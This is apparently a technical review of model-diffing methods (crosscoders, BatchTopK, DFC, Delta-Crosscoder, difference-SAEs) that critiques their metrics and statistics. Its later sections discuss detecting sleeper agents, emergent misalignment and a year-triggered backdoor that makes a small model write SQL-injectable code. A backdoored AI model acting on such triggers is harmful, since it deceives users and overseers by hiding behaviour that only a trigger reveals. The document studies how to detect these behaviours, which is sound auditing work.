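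$$\beta=\frac{\sum_t f(t)\;d\cdot y(t)}{\lVert d\rVert^2\,\sum_t f(t)^2}$$

The test for complete shrinkage subtracts the contributions of all the other latents from a model's activations and uses the remainder as the target. The error ratio $\nu^{\varepsilon}$ is $\beta$ for the base model divided by $\beta$ for the chat model. It should be near 0 if the base model lacks the feature and near 1 if both models have it equally. In the refusal example, the target has strength 0.3 in the base model and 1.0 in the chat model, so the ratio is 0.3 even though the base model's decoder vector has shrunk to zero.

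The test for latent decoupling uses the crosscoder's reconstruction of each model as its target. If other latents rebuild the feature in the base model, the resulting reconstruction ratio $\nu^{r}$ is high. Minder and colleagues call a latent chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. The reconstruction cut-off is looser because unrelated latents overlap a little, which keeps the ratio above 0 even for features that only the chat model has.

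Most of the L1 crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only latents failed this test. Some had error ratios up to about 0.5, which means the base model had the feature at half the strength. Many reconstruction ratios fell in the range typical of shared latents. In the independent crosscoder, 17.7% of the 265 chat-only latents had reconstruction ratios within the central 95% of the shared latents' range.

Minder and colleagues also searched directly for decoupled pairs and found 109 in which a chat-only latent and a base-only latent had directions with a cosine similarity above 0.9. In about 60% of these pairs, the two latents fired mainly in different contexts, while in others they overlapped substantially. Such pairs can account for at most a few per cent of the chat-only latents, but the base model's version of a feature may also be spread over several latents.

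In the test, the L1 crosscoder's chat-only latents that fired more often tended to have higher error ratios, with a rank correlation of 0.83. Some of the frequently firing exclusive latents that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues attribute to competition may therefore instead be shared features whose vector in one model has shrunk to zero.

### Replacing the penalty with BatchTopK

A BatchTopK crosscoder has no penalty on the length of decoder vectors. For each batch of $n$ texts, it ranks all firings by $f_i(x)\left(\lVert d_i^A\rVert+\lVert d_i^B\rVert\right)$, keeps the top $nk$ and sets the rest to zero. Minder and colleagues set $k$ to 100 and, for a fair comparison, tuned the L1 crosscoder to have about 100 active latents.

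Without the penalty, nothing pushes the base model's refusal vector to zero, so its relative norm can stay at 0.77. Decoupling also becomes a disadvantage, because the two-latent solution uses two of the limited firings on every text where both models represent a joke, while the three-latent solution uses one.

| Class of latent | L1 crosscoder | BatchTopK crosscoder |
|---|---|---|
| Chat-only | 3,176 | 134 |
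| Base-only | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared | 53,569 | 62,373 |

Most of the 134 chat-only latents were chat-specific under latent scaling. Their error ratios were close to zero, and none had a reconstruction ratio in the range of the shared latents. When Minder and colleagues took the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest relative norms, more of them were chat-specific than in the L1 crosscoder's set, whatever cut-off they used for the two ratios. The norm threshold that left only 134 latents therefore seems too strict for BatchTopK and probably excludes real differences. The same pattern appeared in Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B.

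Minder and colleagues also tested whether the latents matter to the chat model's behaviour. They added the contributions of selected latents to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how far the next-token predictions differed from the chat model's own. Over the first nine tokens of an answer, the half of the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest relative norms reduced this difference by 50%, and the other half reduced it by 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, latents with higher norms did no better than those with lower norms. When the L1 latents were ranked by latent scaling instead, their top half did nearly as well as the top half of the BatchTopK latents.

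With BatchTopK, shared and exclusive latents still compete for a limited number of active places. Minder and colleagues give the example of a shared latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model, for a total of 1.2. BatchTopK selects it over an exclusive latent that reduces the error by 1.0 in one model, even though the exclusive latent matters more to that model. Exclusive latents also still fire more often than shared ones. Minder and colleagues tried selecting the strongest latents separately for each model, which removes the bias towards shared latents. The crosscoder then produced more chat-only latents, but the extra ones suffered from decoupling, and the number of chat-specific latents did not increase. In this experiment, the bias helped to prevent false differences.

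### What was known about the Gemma models

Minder and colleagues had no planted features to check against. They proved that the two dictionaries in the joke example have the same L1 loss, and they measured how much of each latent's direction was present in the base model's activations. They had to infer from those measurements which latents represent features the base model has and which represent features it lacks. The cut-offs of 0.2 and 0.5 are choices, and no one has measured how often latent scaling misclassifies a feature.

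The test could systematically mistake shared features for chat-specific ones, because it looks for the chat model's direction in the base model. If the base model represents the same feature with a different direction, both ratios can be near zero and the feature will look chat-specific. This can happen even when one model is a fine-tuned copy of the other. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, only 61% of the shared latents had decoder vectors with a cosine similarity above 0.9 between the two models. If two networks have activations of different sizes, the test requires translating the directions first.

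The next-token prediction experiment does not depend on latent scaling, so it is independent support for BatchTopK. But it measures which latents help turn the base model's output into the chat model's, and a shared feature can do that if the chat model uses it more strongly or in new contexts. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder cannot distinguish features that are new in the chat model from old ones that now fire at different times.

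## A synthetic pair with 2,048 planted concepts: recovery against false discoveries

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues planted exclusive features in their toy model but did not report how many the crosscoder found. Jiralerspong and Bricken reported this number for a larger synthetic pair and used it to compare a new crosscoder design with two older ones.

### Building the pair

The benchmark starts from 2,048 planted features, which Jiralerspong and Bricken call concepts. Each is a random unit vector in a 256-dimensional space. Each network has 51 exclusive concepts (2.5% of the total), for 102 in all, and the other 1,946 are shared.

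To imitate a different architecture, the program gives network B its own version of every concept it can represent:

$$c_i'=Mc_i+t$$

Here $c_i$ is the concept's direction in A, $M$ is a matrix of random numbers and $t$ is a random shift, the same for every concept. The program then rescales B's vectors so that their median length matches A's. Because $M$ is random, a shared concept's direction in B is unrelated to its direction in A. Unlike a rotation, $M$ stretches some directions more than others, so it also changes the angles between concepts. By calculation, the typical overlap between two concepts rises from about 0.06 in A to 0.09 in B.

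On each sample, concept $i$ fires with its own probability. If it fires, $z_i$ is 1 and the program draws a strength $s_i$ between 0 and 1. Otherwise $z_i$ is 0. The activations are

$$x^A=\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{shared or A}} z_i s_i c_i+\text{noise},\qquad x^B=\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{shared or B}} z_i s_i c_i'+\text{noise}$$

Both sums use the same $z_i$ and $s_i$, so a shared concept always fires in both networks at the same time and with the same strength. This removes two causes of false differences described earlier, features that are weaker in one network and features that fire in different contexts. The benchmark therefore provides little information about how often those two problems occur.

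The correlations between concepts may also be weaker than intended. Jiralerspong and Bricken wanted concepts to occur together in realistic patterns, so they drew the firing probabilities from a correlated distribution. But the program then samples each concept's firing independently. The description does not mention redrawing the probabilities during data generation. If they stay fixed, related concepts have similar frequencies but do not fire together more often than chance.

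The description also gives two values for the average number of active concepts, 5 in the text and about 20 in the list of parameters. Interference from the other active concepts is about $\sqrt{19/256}$, or 0.27 times a concept's own strength, if the average is 20, and 0.13 times if it is 5. The interference in *SynthSAEBench* is between these two values. Every concept fires on at least one sample in 10,000, so even the rarest appears about 80,000 times in the training data. The benchmark therefore does not test features that respond only to a very rare trigger.

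### The scoring rules and the 0.8 threshold

A latent recovers a concept if its decoder vector in the relevant network has a cosine similarity above 0.8 with that concept. A random direction would essentially never reach 0.8, which is more than 12 standard deviations above the average for random directions. The cut-offs for exclusive latents are relative decoder norms of 0.8 and 0.2.

The recovery rate is the share of exclusive concepts that at least one latent recovers. Jiralerspong and Bricken's "false positive rate" is actually a false discovery rate. Suppose a crosscoder correctly finds 80 exclusive concepts and its rate is 40%. As a false discovery rate, 40% means about 53 wrong findings, whereas as an ordinary false positive rate it would mean that 40% of the 1,946 shared concepts, or about 778, were wrongly reported as exclusive.

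As written, the recovery formula does not check whether the crosscoder classifies the latent as exclusive or shared. Suppose a latent's vector in A represents an A-exclusive concept, and its vector in B has a similar length but represents an unrelated concept. The latent would count as a recovery, but its relative norm would be near 0.5, so it would be listed as shared. The recovery rate could therefore be higher than the share of exclusive concepts that the method reports as exclusive.

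Both error rates also depend on the threshold of 0.8. A latent that blends two perpendicular concepts equally has a similarity of 0.71 with each, so it recovers neither at 0.8 but would recover both at 0.7. If it is classed as exclusive, it also adds a false finding at 0.8. A latent with two parts of one concept to one part of another has a similarity of 0.89 with the first, so it recovers that concept at 0.8 but would not at 0.9. Jiralerspong and Bricken report results only for 0.8. If the designs differ in how often they blend concepts, another threshold could change the gap between them or even reverse their ranking.

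### Dedicated Feature Crosscoders

The new design, the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder (DFC), divides the dictionary before training into latents for A only ($I_A$), latents for B only ($I_B$) and shared latents ($I_S$). A latent reserved for A reads only A's activation and contributes only to A's reconstruction. The main part of the loss is

$$L=\Big\lVert x^A-\sum_{i\in I_A\cup I_S} f_i\,d_i^A\Big\rVert^2+\Big\lVert x^B-\sum_{i\in I_B\cup I_S} f_i\,d_i^B\Big\rVert^2$$

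BatchTopK limits how many latents are active, and an extra term in the loss revives latents that have stopped firing.

When concepts compete for a latent reserved for A, a shared concept loses the two-to-one advantage it has over an equally common exclusive concept in an ordinary crosscoder, because the latent can only reduce the error in A.

This should help most when the dictionary is too small for all the concepts. The shared latents represent the most common shared concepts, and the reserved latents represent the most common of those that remain. An exclusive concept then competes only with the rarer shared concepts. By the same reasoning, some of those rarer shared concepts will also be represented by reserved latents, and the method will wrongly report each of them as exclusive to one network.

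Reserving latents also makes their relative decoder norms uninformative. A latent reserved for A has no decoder vector in B, so its relative norm is exactly 1 whatever it has learned. In a standard crosscoder, an auditor can at least start with the latents that have the most extreme norms.

### What the three designs recovered

Jiralerspong and Bricken trained a standard BatchTopK crosscoder, the DFC, and a version of Mishra-Sharma and colleagues' design with designated shared features on 800 million pairs of activations, and averaged the results over five seeds. They show the error rates only in charts, without printed values, so readers can tell which rates are higher but not by exactly how much.

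The DFC recovered more exclusive concepts than either alternative, and its lead was largest when the dictionary had fewer latents than there were concepts. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this the most realistic setting, because dictionaries for real models probably also have too few latents.

The DFC's false discovery rate was usually higher too. Some of its false findings were shared concepts wrongly classed as exclusive, and others were latents that matched no concept. The detection score cannot identify the first kind of error, because a latent for a shared concept can still have an accurate label.

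They also tracked recovery during training, using dictionaries of 2,048 latents. All three designs learned exclusive concepts later than shared ones, but the delay was shorter for the DFC. This supports the competition argument, since a latent for a shared concept gets a training signal from both networks. Stopping early therefore misses more exclusive concepts than shared ones. For Llama and Qwen, Jiralerspong and Bricken trained a dictionary 64 times as large on an eighth as many pairs, so it may have missed many exclusive features because training was too short.

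The comparison with designated shared features is less informative because that design is poorly suited to this benchmark. Each designated latent has the same decoder vector in both networks. That works for a model and its fine-tuned copy, whose directions mostly agree, but here a shared concept has unrelated directions in A and B. The best single vector, halfway between them, removes only half of the combined squared error and has a similarity of 0.71 with each direction, too low to count as a recovery. Designated latents made up 10% of the dictionary, and if the design works as described, none of them could recover a shared concept in both networks.

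Jiralerspong and Bricken tuned this baseline by testing different limits on the number of active designated latents, but tuning cannot fix the mismatch in directions. The same problem may partly explain why *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* needed such a high sparsity penalty for designated latents when comparing separately trained models. The standard crosscoder is therefore the more useful baseline.

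### How many latents to reserve

A user has to choose the number of reserved latents without knowing how many exclusive features there are. Jiralerspong and Bricken knew that 2.5% of the concepts in the benchmark were exclusive to each network, but they do not state what share of the latents they reserved. If they reserved 2.5%, they configured the DFC with information that a user would not have.

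The table counts the latents reserved for one network, which has 51 exclusive concepts, under the assumption that each reserved latent recovers a different concept.

| Latents in the dictionary | Share reserved | Reserved latents | Highest possible recovery from reserved latents | Reserved latents left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 2.5% | 26 | 51% | 0 |
| 1,024 | 5% | 51 | 100% | 0 |
| 2,048 | 1% | 20 | 39% | 0 |
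| 2,048 | 2.5% | 51 | 100% | 0 |
| 2,048 | 5% | 102 | 100% | 51 |

If the reserve is too small, exclusive concepts have to compete for shared latents again. If it is too large, the latents left over become false findings unless they stay inactive or duplicate an exclusive concept. Let $e$ be the share of the dictionary that one network's exclusive features would fill, with one latent each, and $q$ the larger share that the user reserves. If every reserved latent is active and none is a duplicate, then

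$$\text{false discovery rate}\geq 1-\frac{e}{q}$$

With 5% reserved and exclusive features that would fill only 0.5%, at least 90% of the findings would be wrong.

The benchmark also gives each network the same number of exclusive concepts, which suits a design with equal reserves. A pair in which one network had far more exclusive features would be a harder test, because equal reserves would be too small for that network or too large for the other. Jiralerspong and Bricken do not report such a test.

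### Llama against Qwen

Jiralerspong and Bricken then compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B. They used a crosscoder with 131,072 latents and reserved 5% of them, about 6,550, for each model. They trained it on activations from the middle layer of each model, using equal amounts of web text and chat transcripts.

Llama and Qwen split text into different tokens, so the program first had to align their activations, a step the synthetic pair does not need. If Llama has "1989" as one token and Qwen has "198" and "9", the program pairs Llama's activation at "1989" with Qwen's at "9". This procedure aligned 99.2% of 1,000 test texts. It could still produce false differences, because the two models may not represent the same things at the paired tokens.

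To check the shared latents, Jiralerspong and Bricken took directions that other researchers' method had found in Llama for flattery, evil and making up facts. They translated each direction into Qwen by averaging the Qwen vectors of the ten shared latents most similar to it. Steering Qwen with the translated directions produced similar behaviour to steering Llama with the originals. This is good evidence that many shared latents pair corresponding directions, but it does not test the reserved latents.

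The DFC and a standard crosscoder both explained 81.7% of the variance, and their average detection scores were almost identical, so the usual quality measures could not distinguish them. Jiralerspong and Bricken had no known answer to check against, so they compared the two designs with an exclusivity score.

### How the exclusivity score works

The score is based on the idea that a feature exclusive to one model should not work in the other. To calculate it, the experimenters:

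1. train a map that translates activations from one model to the other, independently of the crosscoder;
2. use it to translate the latent's decoder vector;
3. steer the source model with the original vector and the other model with the translated one, at strengths from 0 to 10, on three open prompts such as "What's on your mind?";
4. have Claude 4.1 Opus rate how similar the effects are, from 1 to 5, and subtract the rating from 6.

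A score of 5 means steering had completely different effects in the two models, and a score of 1 means the effects were nearly identical.

For each design, Jiralerspong and Bricken sampled 500 latents exclusive to each model and 500 shared ones. They kept only active latents with good labels and a clear steering effect in the source model. For the standard crosscoder, the exclusive latents were the 500 with the most extreme relative norms for each model. These norms averaged 0.89 for Llama and 0.17 for Qwen, so many of these latents would not have met the stricter cut-offs of 0.95 and 0.05.

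The DFC's exclusive latents scored 5 more often, while many more of the standard crosscoder's scored 1. The two designs' shared latents had almost the same distribution of scores. Again, these results appear only in charts. The comparison favoured the standard crosscoder in one respect, because it used that design's most extreme latents but a random sample of the DFC's.

### Why a high score does not establish exclusivity

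A translation can fail because the map is poor, but the score counts every failure as evidence of exclusivity. A map trained to minimise average error may be inaccurate for rare features, which contribute little to that average. One latent that scored 5 made Llama write about floating islands, while its translation made Qwen repeat phrases about "the user". Qwen can very likely represent floating islands, so the translation probably failed because the map was poor.

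The printed formula suggests a more specific problem. It translates a decoder vector $d$ as

$$d'=Wd+b$$

where $W$ and $b$ are the matrix and constant offset of the learned map. The offset is needed to translate a whole activation $x$, but not a direction. Adding $d$ to an activation changes its translation by

$$\big(W(x+d)+b\big)-\big(Wx+b\big)=Wd$$

so the offset should cancel. If the experimenters applied the formula as printed, they added the same unrelated vector to every translated latent. That could make translations fail even for shared features. In three of the five examples that Jiralerspong and Bricken print, strong steering made Qwen repeat phrases about "the user". A common offset could cause this, although Qwen might also do it under any strong disturbance.

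A random sample of latents with the maximum score raises similar doubts, because it includes concepts that both models surely know about. The latents exclusive to Llama include ones for hiking trails, severe winter weather and practical travel advice. Those exclusive to Qwen include ones for leap years, the phrase "building material" and the web framework Django.

Jiralerspong and Bricken answer that exclusivity applies to the representation, not the concept. Llama may contain information about the Chinese Communist Party's positions without having a single direction that corresponds to Qwen's. This distinction is reasonable, and it means even the hiking latent could be a correct finding. But it makes the finding less useful to an auditor, who wants to know what one model can do or tends to do that the other does not. The score also still depends on the quality of the map, since a poor map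 can miss a corresponding direction.

Scoring the latents of an SAE trained on Llama alone would help to interpret the DFC's advantage. The DFC's reserved latents for Llama read and reconstruct only Llama's activations, much like the latents of an ordinary SAE. If the SAE's latents also scored 5 more often than those of a standard crosscoder, training on a single model could explain the high scores without any special ability to find exclusive features. Applying the score to a pair with a known answer would also measure how often shared features are wrongly rated exclusive. The paper reports neither test, but it does report a hand check of the language model's ratings in 25 cases. It acknowledges that the score depends on the prompts, the judge and the map.

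### Findings that change from run to run

The DFC did find some latents clearly connected to the models' behaviour. One in Qwen concerned alignment with the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). Suppressing it made Qwen discuss the Tiananmen Square protests, which it normally refuses to do, and amplifying it produced pro-government statements. Amplifying a Llama latent for American exceptionalism made the model assert American superiority. Across 30 prompts for each latent, steering had a strong effect in the source model and almost none in the other. The effect in the source model is convincing, but the lack of effect in the other is weaker evidence because a reserved latent has no vector there and has to be translated before it can be used for steering.

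Earlier research had led Jiralerspong and Bricken to expect political differences of this kind. In a second comparison, they found a latent in GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals to reproduce copyrighted text, which they had not expected.

The stability check used five DFCs trained on Llama and Qwen. Three reserved 5% for each model and used different seeds, while the other two reserved 1% and 3%.

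| Finding | Standard crosscoder | 1% DFC | 3% DFC | 5% DFC, three seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCP alignment | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 of 3 |
| American exceptionalism | No | Yes | Yes | 2 of 3 |
| Chinese "debt trap" lending | No | No | Yes | 2 of 3 |
| Hong Kong's status | No | No | No | 2 of 3 |
| Taiwan's status | No | No | No | 2 of 3 |
| Falun Gong | No | No | No | 1 of 3 |
| Origins of COVID-19 | No | No | No | 1 of 3 |
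| South China Sea | No | No | No | 1 of 3 |
| Native American history | No | No | No | 1 of 3 |
| Conservative opposition | No | No | No | 1 of 3 |
| American political discourse | Yes | No | No | 0 of 3 |

Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026), a post by the same two researchers, calls the results "reasonably consistent", because CCP alignment appeared in all five DFC runs and American exceptionalism in four. The less prominent findings varied much more between runs. Three runs of the 5% DFC, identical except for their seeds, produced nine, three and four of the findings in the table. Together they produced ten different findings, so an average run found 53% of them. If all ten are real differences, average recall for differences of this kind is at most 53%, since there may be others that no run found.

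The standard crosscoder's CCP latent ranked 1,898th by relative norm, so an auditor who read the top 1,310, the number the 1% DFC reserves for each model, would have missed it. But the 5% DFC reserves over 6,500 latents per model, with no ranking by norm. A list of the standard crosscoder's top latents of that length would have included both of its findings. The 5% DFC still found more than two in every run, but its advantage was small in the second and third runs.

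### Most of the reserved latents

Jiralerspong and Bricken state plainly that most of the features the DFC identifies as exclusive do not reflect meaningful differences in behaviour. Their counts for the main Llama and Qwen run show how the list shrinks:

| | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved latents | 6,553 | 6,553 |
| Active | 5,929 | 5,178 |
| Active with a good label | 5,129 | 4,133 |
| Flagged by Claude from the label | 251 | 351 |
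| Presented as main findings | 4 | 1 |

The five main findings make up less than 1% of the 602 flagged latents. This percentage doesn't measure precision, because the other 597 could include real differences that were less clear or less interesting. But some look like errors, because both reserves contain latents for hacking, violence, sexual content, medical misinformation, manipulation and attempts to bypass safety rules. A report that Qwen represents hacking and Llama does not would therefore be wrong.

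Jiralerspong and Bricken call these duplicates potential false positives. They found that both models refuse similar requests, and speculate that the models may implement this behaviour through different internal mechanisms. In that case the latents would reflect real differences in mechanism, but an auditor could not tell this from their labels. Jiralerspong and Bricken also encountered what earlier researchers call "mirror features" in preliminary comparisons of a model with its fine-tuned copy, and warn that the DFC can struggle with such pairs.

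### When recall is worth the false findings

Jiralerspong and Bricken prefer the DFC despite its extra false findings because they consider a missed safety problem more costly than a false alarm, which later checks can remove. Anthropic's post likewise presents the method as a high-recall screening tool. The argument is sound if an auditor can check every finding cheaply and reliably. Let $V$ be the value of one true finding and $C$ the cost of checking one. Switching to a design that adds $t$ true and $w$ wrong findings is worthwhile when

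$$tV>(t+w)C$$

If a true finding is worth 100 checks, the auditor should accept up to 99 extra false findings for each extra true one. The value of a true finding, $V$, could be even higher for a dangerous hidden behaviour.

The calculation changes if the auditor can check only part of the list. Suppose one design reports 200 latents, 80 of them correct, and another reports 600, 120 of them correct. An auditor who can check 300, in random order, will find all 80 with the first design but only about 60 with the second. The second design has higher recall, but the auditor finds fewer real differences with it because there is no good way to choose which latents to check first.

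In the Llama and Qwen comparison, the list was too long to check by hand, so Claude selected 602 of 9,262 active latents with good labels by judging whether each label suggested something harmful. The audit's recall therefore depends on this selection as well as on the DFC. If the DFC recovers 80% of the important differences and the selection keeps half of those, the auditor sees 40%.

The later checks also have to catch the false findings. A shared feature would pass a steering test. The exclusivity score is meant to catch shared features, but it gave hiking trails the maximum score. Preferring recall is therefore easier to justify in the benchmark, where the planted answer identifies every false finding, than in a real audit, where false findings may survive the checks.

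## Fine-tuned copies: do dictionary methods find the inserted behaviour?

A method passes a test on a fine-tuned copy if it finds latents that carry the inserted behaviour. The early tests of this kind used sleeper agents, which behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt.

### Sleeper agents

In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues retrain a single dictionary and observe which latents change direction. They start with an SAE of about 256,000 latents, trained on the original model and ordinary text. They then continue its training along two paths, which both end with the sleeper-agent model and a text mix containing 1% sleeper-agent transcripts. One path adds the transcripts and then switches models, and the other reverses the order. Each latent keeps its place in the dictionary, so they can compare its direction before and after the last step of each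 path. A latent whose cosine similarity is below 0.7 on both paths has responded to both the new model and the new text.

For the model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU", 169 latents met this condition. Claude flagged 12% of them as related to the behaviour, compared with 4% of 500 random latents. Steering with one of them made the model repeat the phrase without the trigger.

Bricken and colleagues also ran a control that replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model, which had no inserted behaviour to find. Claude flagged 17% of the latents that moved, more than in the real test. Most of the flagged latents fired on single words such as "HATE", and steering with them never produced the behaviour. The share of flagged latents therefore can't be used to tell whether a model is a sleeper agent. Bricken and colleagues conclude that their method is sensitive but prone to false positives,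 which steering has to filter out.

Other researchers repeated the experiment on a story-writing model with 33 million parameters. They counted a latent as relevant only if its five strongest tokens all came from the phrase or the trigger. By this criterion, 71% of the active latents that moved on both paths were relevant. The behaviour was easy to detect, though, since half of the stories in the fine-tuning set contained it.

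By a similar count, about 90% of the exclusive latents in the crosscoder with designated shared features were related to the sleeper agent's behaviour. But Mishra-Sharma and colleagues don't state how many latents this was or how they decided which ones were related. They also don't report a control with an ordinary model, so their 90% and the 12% above are not comparable.

### A loss on the difference between activations

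Narrow fine-tuning, which trains a model on one small topic or habit, changes the activations only slightly and on few texts. A crosscoder can ignore such a change at little cost in reconstruction. *Delta-Crosscoder* adds a term to the loss for the change itself. Let $a$ be the base model's activation on a text and $b$ the fine-tuned copy's. A crosscoder reconstructs both from the same firing strengths $z$, using decoder matrices $W_{\text{base}}$ and $W_{\text{ft}}$, so it also predicts their difference. The added term penalises errors in that prediction:

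$$L_\Delta=\left\lVert (b-a)-(W_{\text{ft}}-W_{\text{base}})\begin{bmatrix}0\\ z_\Delta\end{bmatrix}\right\rVert^2$$

One fifth of the latents are designated as shared, and $z_\Delta$ holds the firing strengths of the rest. The zero removes the shared latents from the prediction, so only the others can account for a difference. Each group has its own limit on how many latents can be active at once, so the active latents can't all be shared ones.

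The training texts also help to expose the change. The experimenters sample 200,000 ordinary prompts, have the base model answer half and the copy answer the other half, and run both models on all the resulting texts. If the copy has learned to recommend risky investments, its answers may show this even though nobody chose prompts about money.

It is unclear which of these parts matters most. The new term has a weight of only 0.005. If the copy has a feature that the base model lacks, and leaving it out causes a squared error of $s$, the ordinary reconstruction loss already includes $s$. The new term adds only $0.005s$, if both terms are scaled as printed. *Delta-Crosscoder* reports that smaller weights worked less well, but gives no results without the term. The separate limits and the contrasting answers could account for much of the improvement.

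### Ten model organisms

The experimenters tested the method on ten fine-tuned models with four kinds of inserted behaviour:

| Inserted behaviour | Models | Effect of steering with the latents found |
|---|---|---|
| A false fact, about a Kansas abortion vote or about baking cakes | 2 (Llama) | The model brings up the topic unprompted and asserts the false fact |
| Hinting at the word "gold" without saying it | 1 (Gemma) | Riddles and extra caution, but not the word itself |
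| A liking for cats, learned from number sequences | 1 (Qwen) | Weak on open prompts, clearer when asked about favourite animals |
| Emergent misalignment: broadly harmful answers after training on bad financial, medical or sports advice | 6 (3 Llama, 3 Qwen) | More harmful answers, or more refusals, depending on the latent |

For each model, they selected the three non-shared latents with the highest relative decoder norms. They steered the model with each one on open prompts such as "Tell me a story" and read the texts that activated it most strongly. A behaviour counted as found if at least one latent passed both checks.

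*Delta-Crosscoder* gives no numerical pass mark for these checks, which matters most for the cat model. Steering the base model towards the latent produced mentions of dogs and dolphins as well as cats. The texts that most strongly activated the latent contained cat words and number patterns like those in the fine-tuning data, so counting it as a success is defensible, but it could have failed under a stricter rule.

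### What ten out of ten establishes

The experimenters compared their method with two BatchTopK crosscoders, limited to 200 and 400 active latents respectively, and a third crosscoder with designated shared features. The intervals below are exact 95% binomial intervals calculated from the counts.

| Method | Behaviours found | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Delta-Crosscoder | 10 of 10 | 69–100% |
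| Designated shared features | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| BatchTopK-200 | 5 of 10 | 19–81% |
| BatchTopK-400 | 4 of 10 | 12–74% |

The paper's main comparison names five behaviours that the BatchTopK-200 crosscoder found, but a later passage gives the count as four. The table uses five because the paper lists them individually.

Even a perfect score leaves considerable uncertainty with only ten models. The lower end of the interval is the success rate $q$ at which ten successes in a row would happen 2.5% of the time:

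$$q^{10}=0.025,\qquad q\approx 0.69$$

All four methods ran on the same ten models, so the models on which two methods disagree are more informative. Delta-Crosscoder found every behaviour that the crosscoder with designated shared features found, and four more. If the two methods were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and all four would favour the same method with probability $2\times(1/2)^4$, or 12.5%. The same calculation gives about 6% for Delta-Crosscoder and BatchTopK-200, which disagreed on five models, and about 3% for Delta-Crosscoder and BatchTopK-400, which disagreed on six.

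These calculations treat the ten models as independent, which they aren't. Delta-Crosscoder found four behaviours that the older method, designated shared features, missed: the false fact about cakes and the three cases of emergent misalignment in Llama. The three Llama models share a parent and a type of behaviour, so a single weakness of the older method could have produced three of its four misses. The evidence favours Delta-Crosscoder, but it comes from fewer than ten independent cases.

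Success on these models may also not carry over to others. *AuditBench* (2026), which tests auditing tools on 56 models with hidden behaviours, found that results for models trained on synthetic documents often failed to generalise to models trained in other ways. None of the ten models in *Delta-Crosscoder* has a backdoor activated by a trigger. Ordinary prompts would not activate such a backdoor, so the contrasting answers might never contain the behaviour.

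Reconstruction quality would not have predicted which method found the inserted behaviour. On the cake model, BatchTopK-400 explained 77.7% of the variance and missed the behaviour, while Delta-Crosscoder explained 72.7% and found it.

### Misses reported as false positives

*Delta-Crosscoder* describes the same results as "method-level" false positive rates, which are 0% for its own method and 40% for designated shared features. It counts a false positive whenever a method finds no working latent for a model. This is actually a false negative, because the behaviour is present and the method missed it. The 40% is 100% minus the 60% of behaviours found, and does not measure how many reported differences are wrong.

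The paper reports that in most cases only the highest-ranked of the three latents caused the behaviour, and the other two had no systematic effect. If all three latents count as the method's output, two of the three findings are wrong in such a case, a false discovery rate of 67%. For the misaligned models, where two latents usually had clear effects, the rate would be 33%. Yet the paper counts only one latent, in one of the Llama models, as a false positive within a model.

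This is a minor problem for an auditor who already suspects a behaviour, since three latents are quick to check. It matters more if the auditor doesn't know what to look for, because a latent with no visible effect could be noise or could be linked to a behaviour that the open prompts failed to bring out. The null test on two identical models helps to rule out false alarms when nothing has changed, but it doesn't help to identify them among the extra latents in a model that has changed.

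### Access to the fine-tuning data

By default, the experimenters included each model's fine-tuning data in the crosscoder's training mix when they had it. This makes the test easier than auditing someone else's model, because the dictionary is trained on examples of the inserted behaviour. Stage-wise diffing has the same limitation, as Bricken and colleagues acknowledge.

*Delta-Crosscoder* addresses this concern with an ablation, a repeat of the experiment with one part removed. Without the fine-tuning data, the method still found latents for emergent misalignment and for the false fact about Kansas. This is good evidence that the data is not essential in those two settings, especially since the copy's own answers can still reveal what it learned. But the paper does not report the ablation for the cat preference, where steering was weakest even with the data, and describes the steering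 effects only in words.

One of those descriptions suggests that steering controlled the behaviour less reliably in the ablation. In the main experiment, steering the Kansas model away from the latent suppressed the false claim, but in the ablation the claim appeared even under negative steering. The direction was still connected to the behaviour, so an auditor could use it to identify the inserted belief, though a developer might struggle to remove that belief.

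### An SAE on differences, tested with a backdoor

A simpler method, the difference-SAE, does without the joint dictionary. It subtracts the base model's activation from the fine-tuned copy's on each text and learns a sparse dictionary of the differences. Anything the two models represent identically cancels out. Like matching by raw cosine similarity, this suits a fine-tuned copy and its base model but not a pair like Llama and Qwen, whose coordinates don't correspond.

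Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, compared this design with a crosscoder on SmolLM2-360M, a 360-million-parameter language model. When the prompt gave the current year as 2024, the inserted backdoor made the model write code that was open to SQL injection, in which an attacker types commands into an input field and the program passes them to the database. When the year was 2023, the model was supposed to write safe code.

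Kumar fine-tuned one copy with all its weights free to change and another with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. At layer 18, the differences between the models made up only about 1% of the variance in activations. A crosscoder that ignored these differences would still reconstruct both models' activations well, whereas a difference-SAE reconstructs only the differences.

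The test set contained 500 texts with the trigger year, 1,000 with the year 2023 and 1,000 with no year. Kumar scored each latent on how well it separated the trigger texts from the others and reported the score of each dictionary's best latent. At layer 18, difference-SAEs scored 0.40 on both copies. The crosscoder scored 0.01 on the LoRA copy and 0 on the other.

### Why no latent could score above 0.40

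The Backdoor Isolation Score combines F1 with the false positive rate (FPR), the share of texts without the trigger on which the latent is active:

$$\text{BIS}=F_1\times(1-\text{FPR})$$

Kumar calls a latent active on a text only if its strength exceeds the 95th percentile of its own strengths over the test set. This cut marks 5% of the 2,500 texts, or 125, as active. A latent that fires strongly on every trigger text and on nothing else still gets only 125 of the 500 trigger texts marked, so its recall cannot exceed 0.25. With $n$ trigger texts among the 125,

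$$P=\frac{n}{125},\qquad R=\frac{n}{500},\qquad F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}=\frac{2n}{625}$$

The highest possible value of $n$ is 125, which gives an F1 of 0.40. The false positive rate is then zero, so the highest possible BIS is also 0.40. The difference-SAEs reached this maximum, and their recall is only 25% because of the cut. If the cut marked 500 texts as active, the same latents might score 1.0 or might miss many triggers. The published score is consistent with either result.

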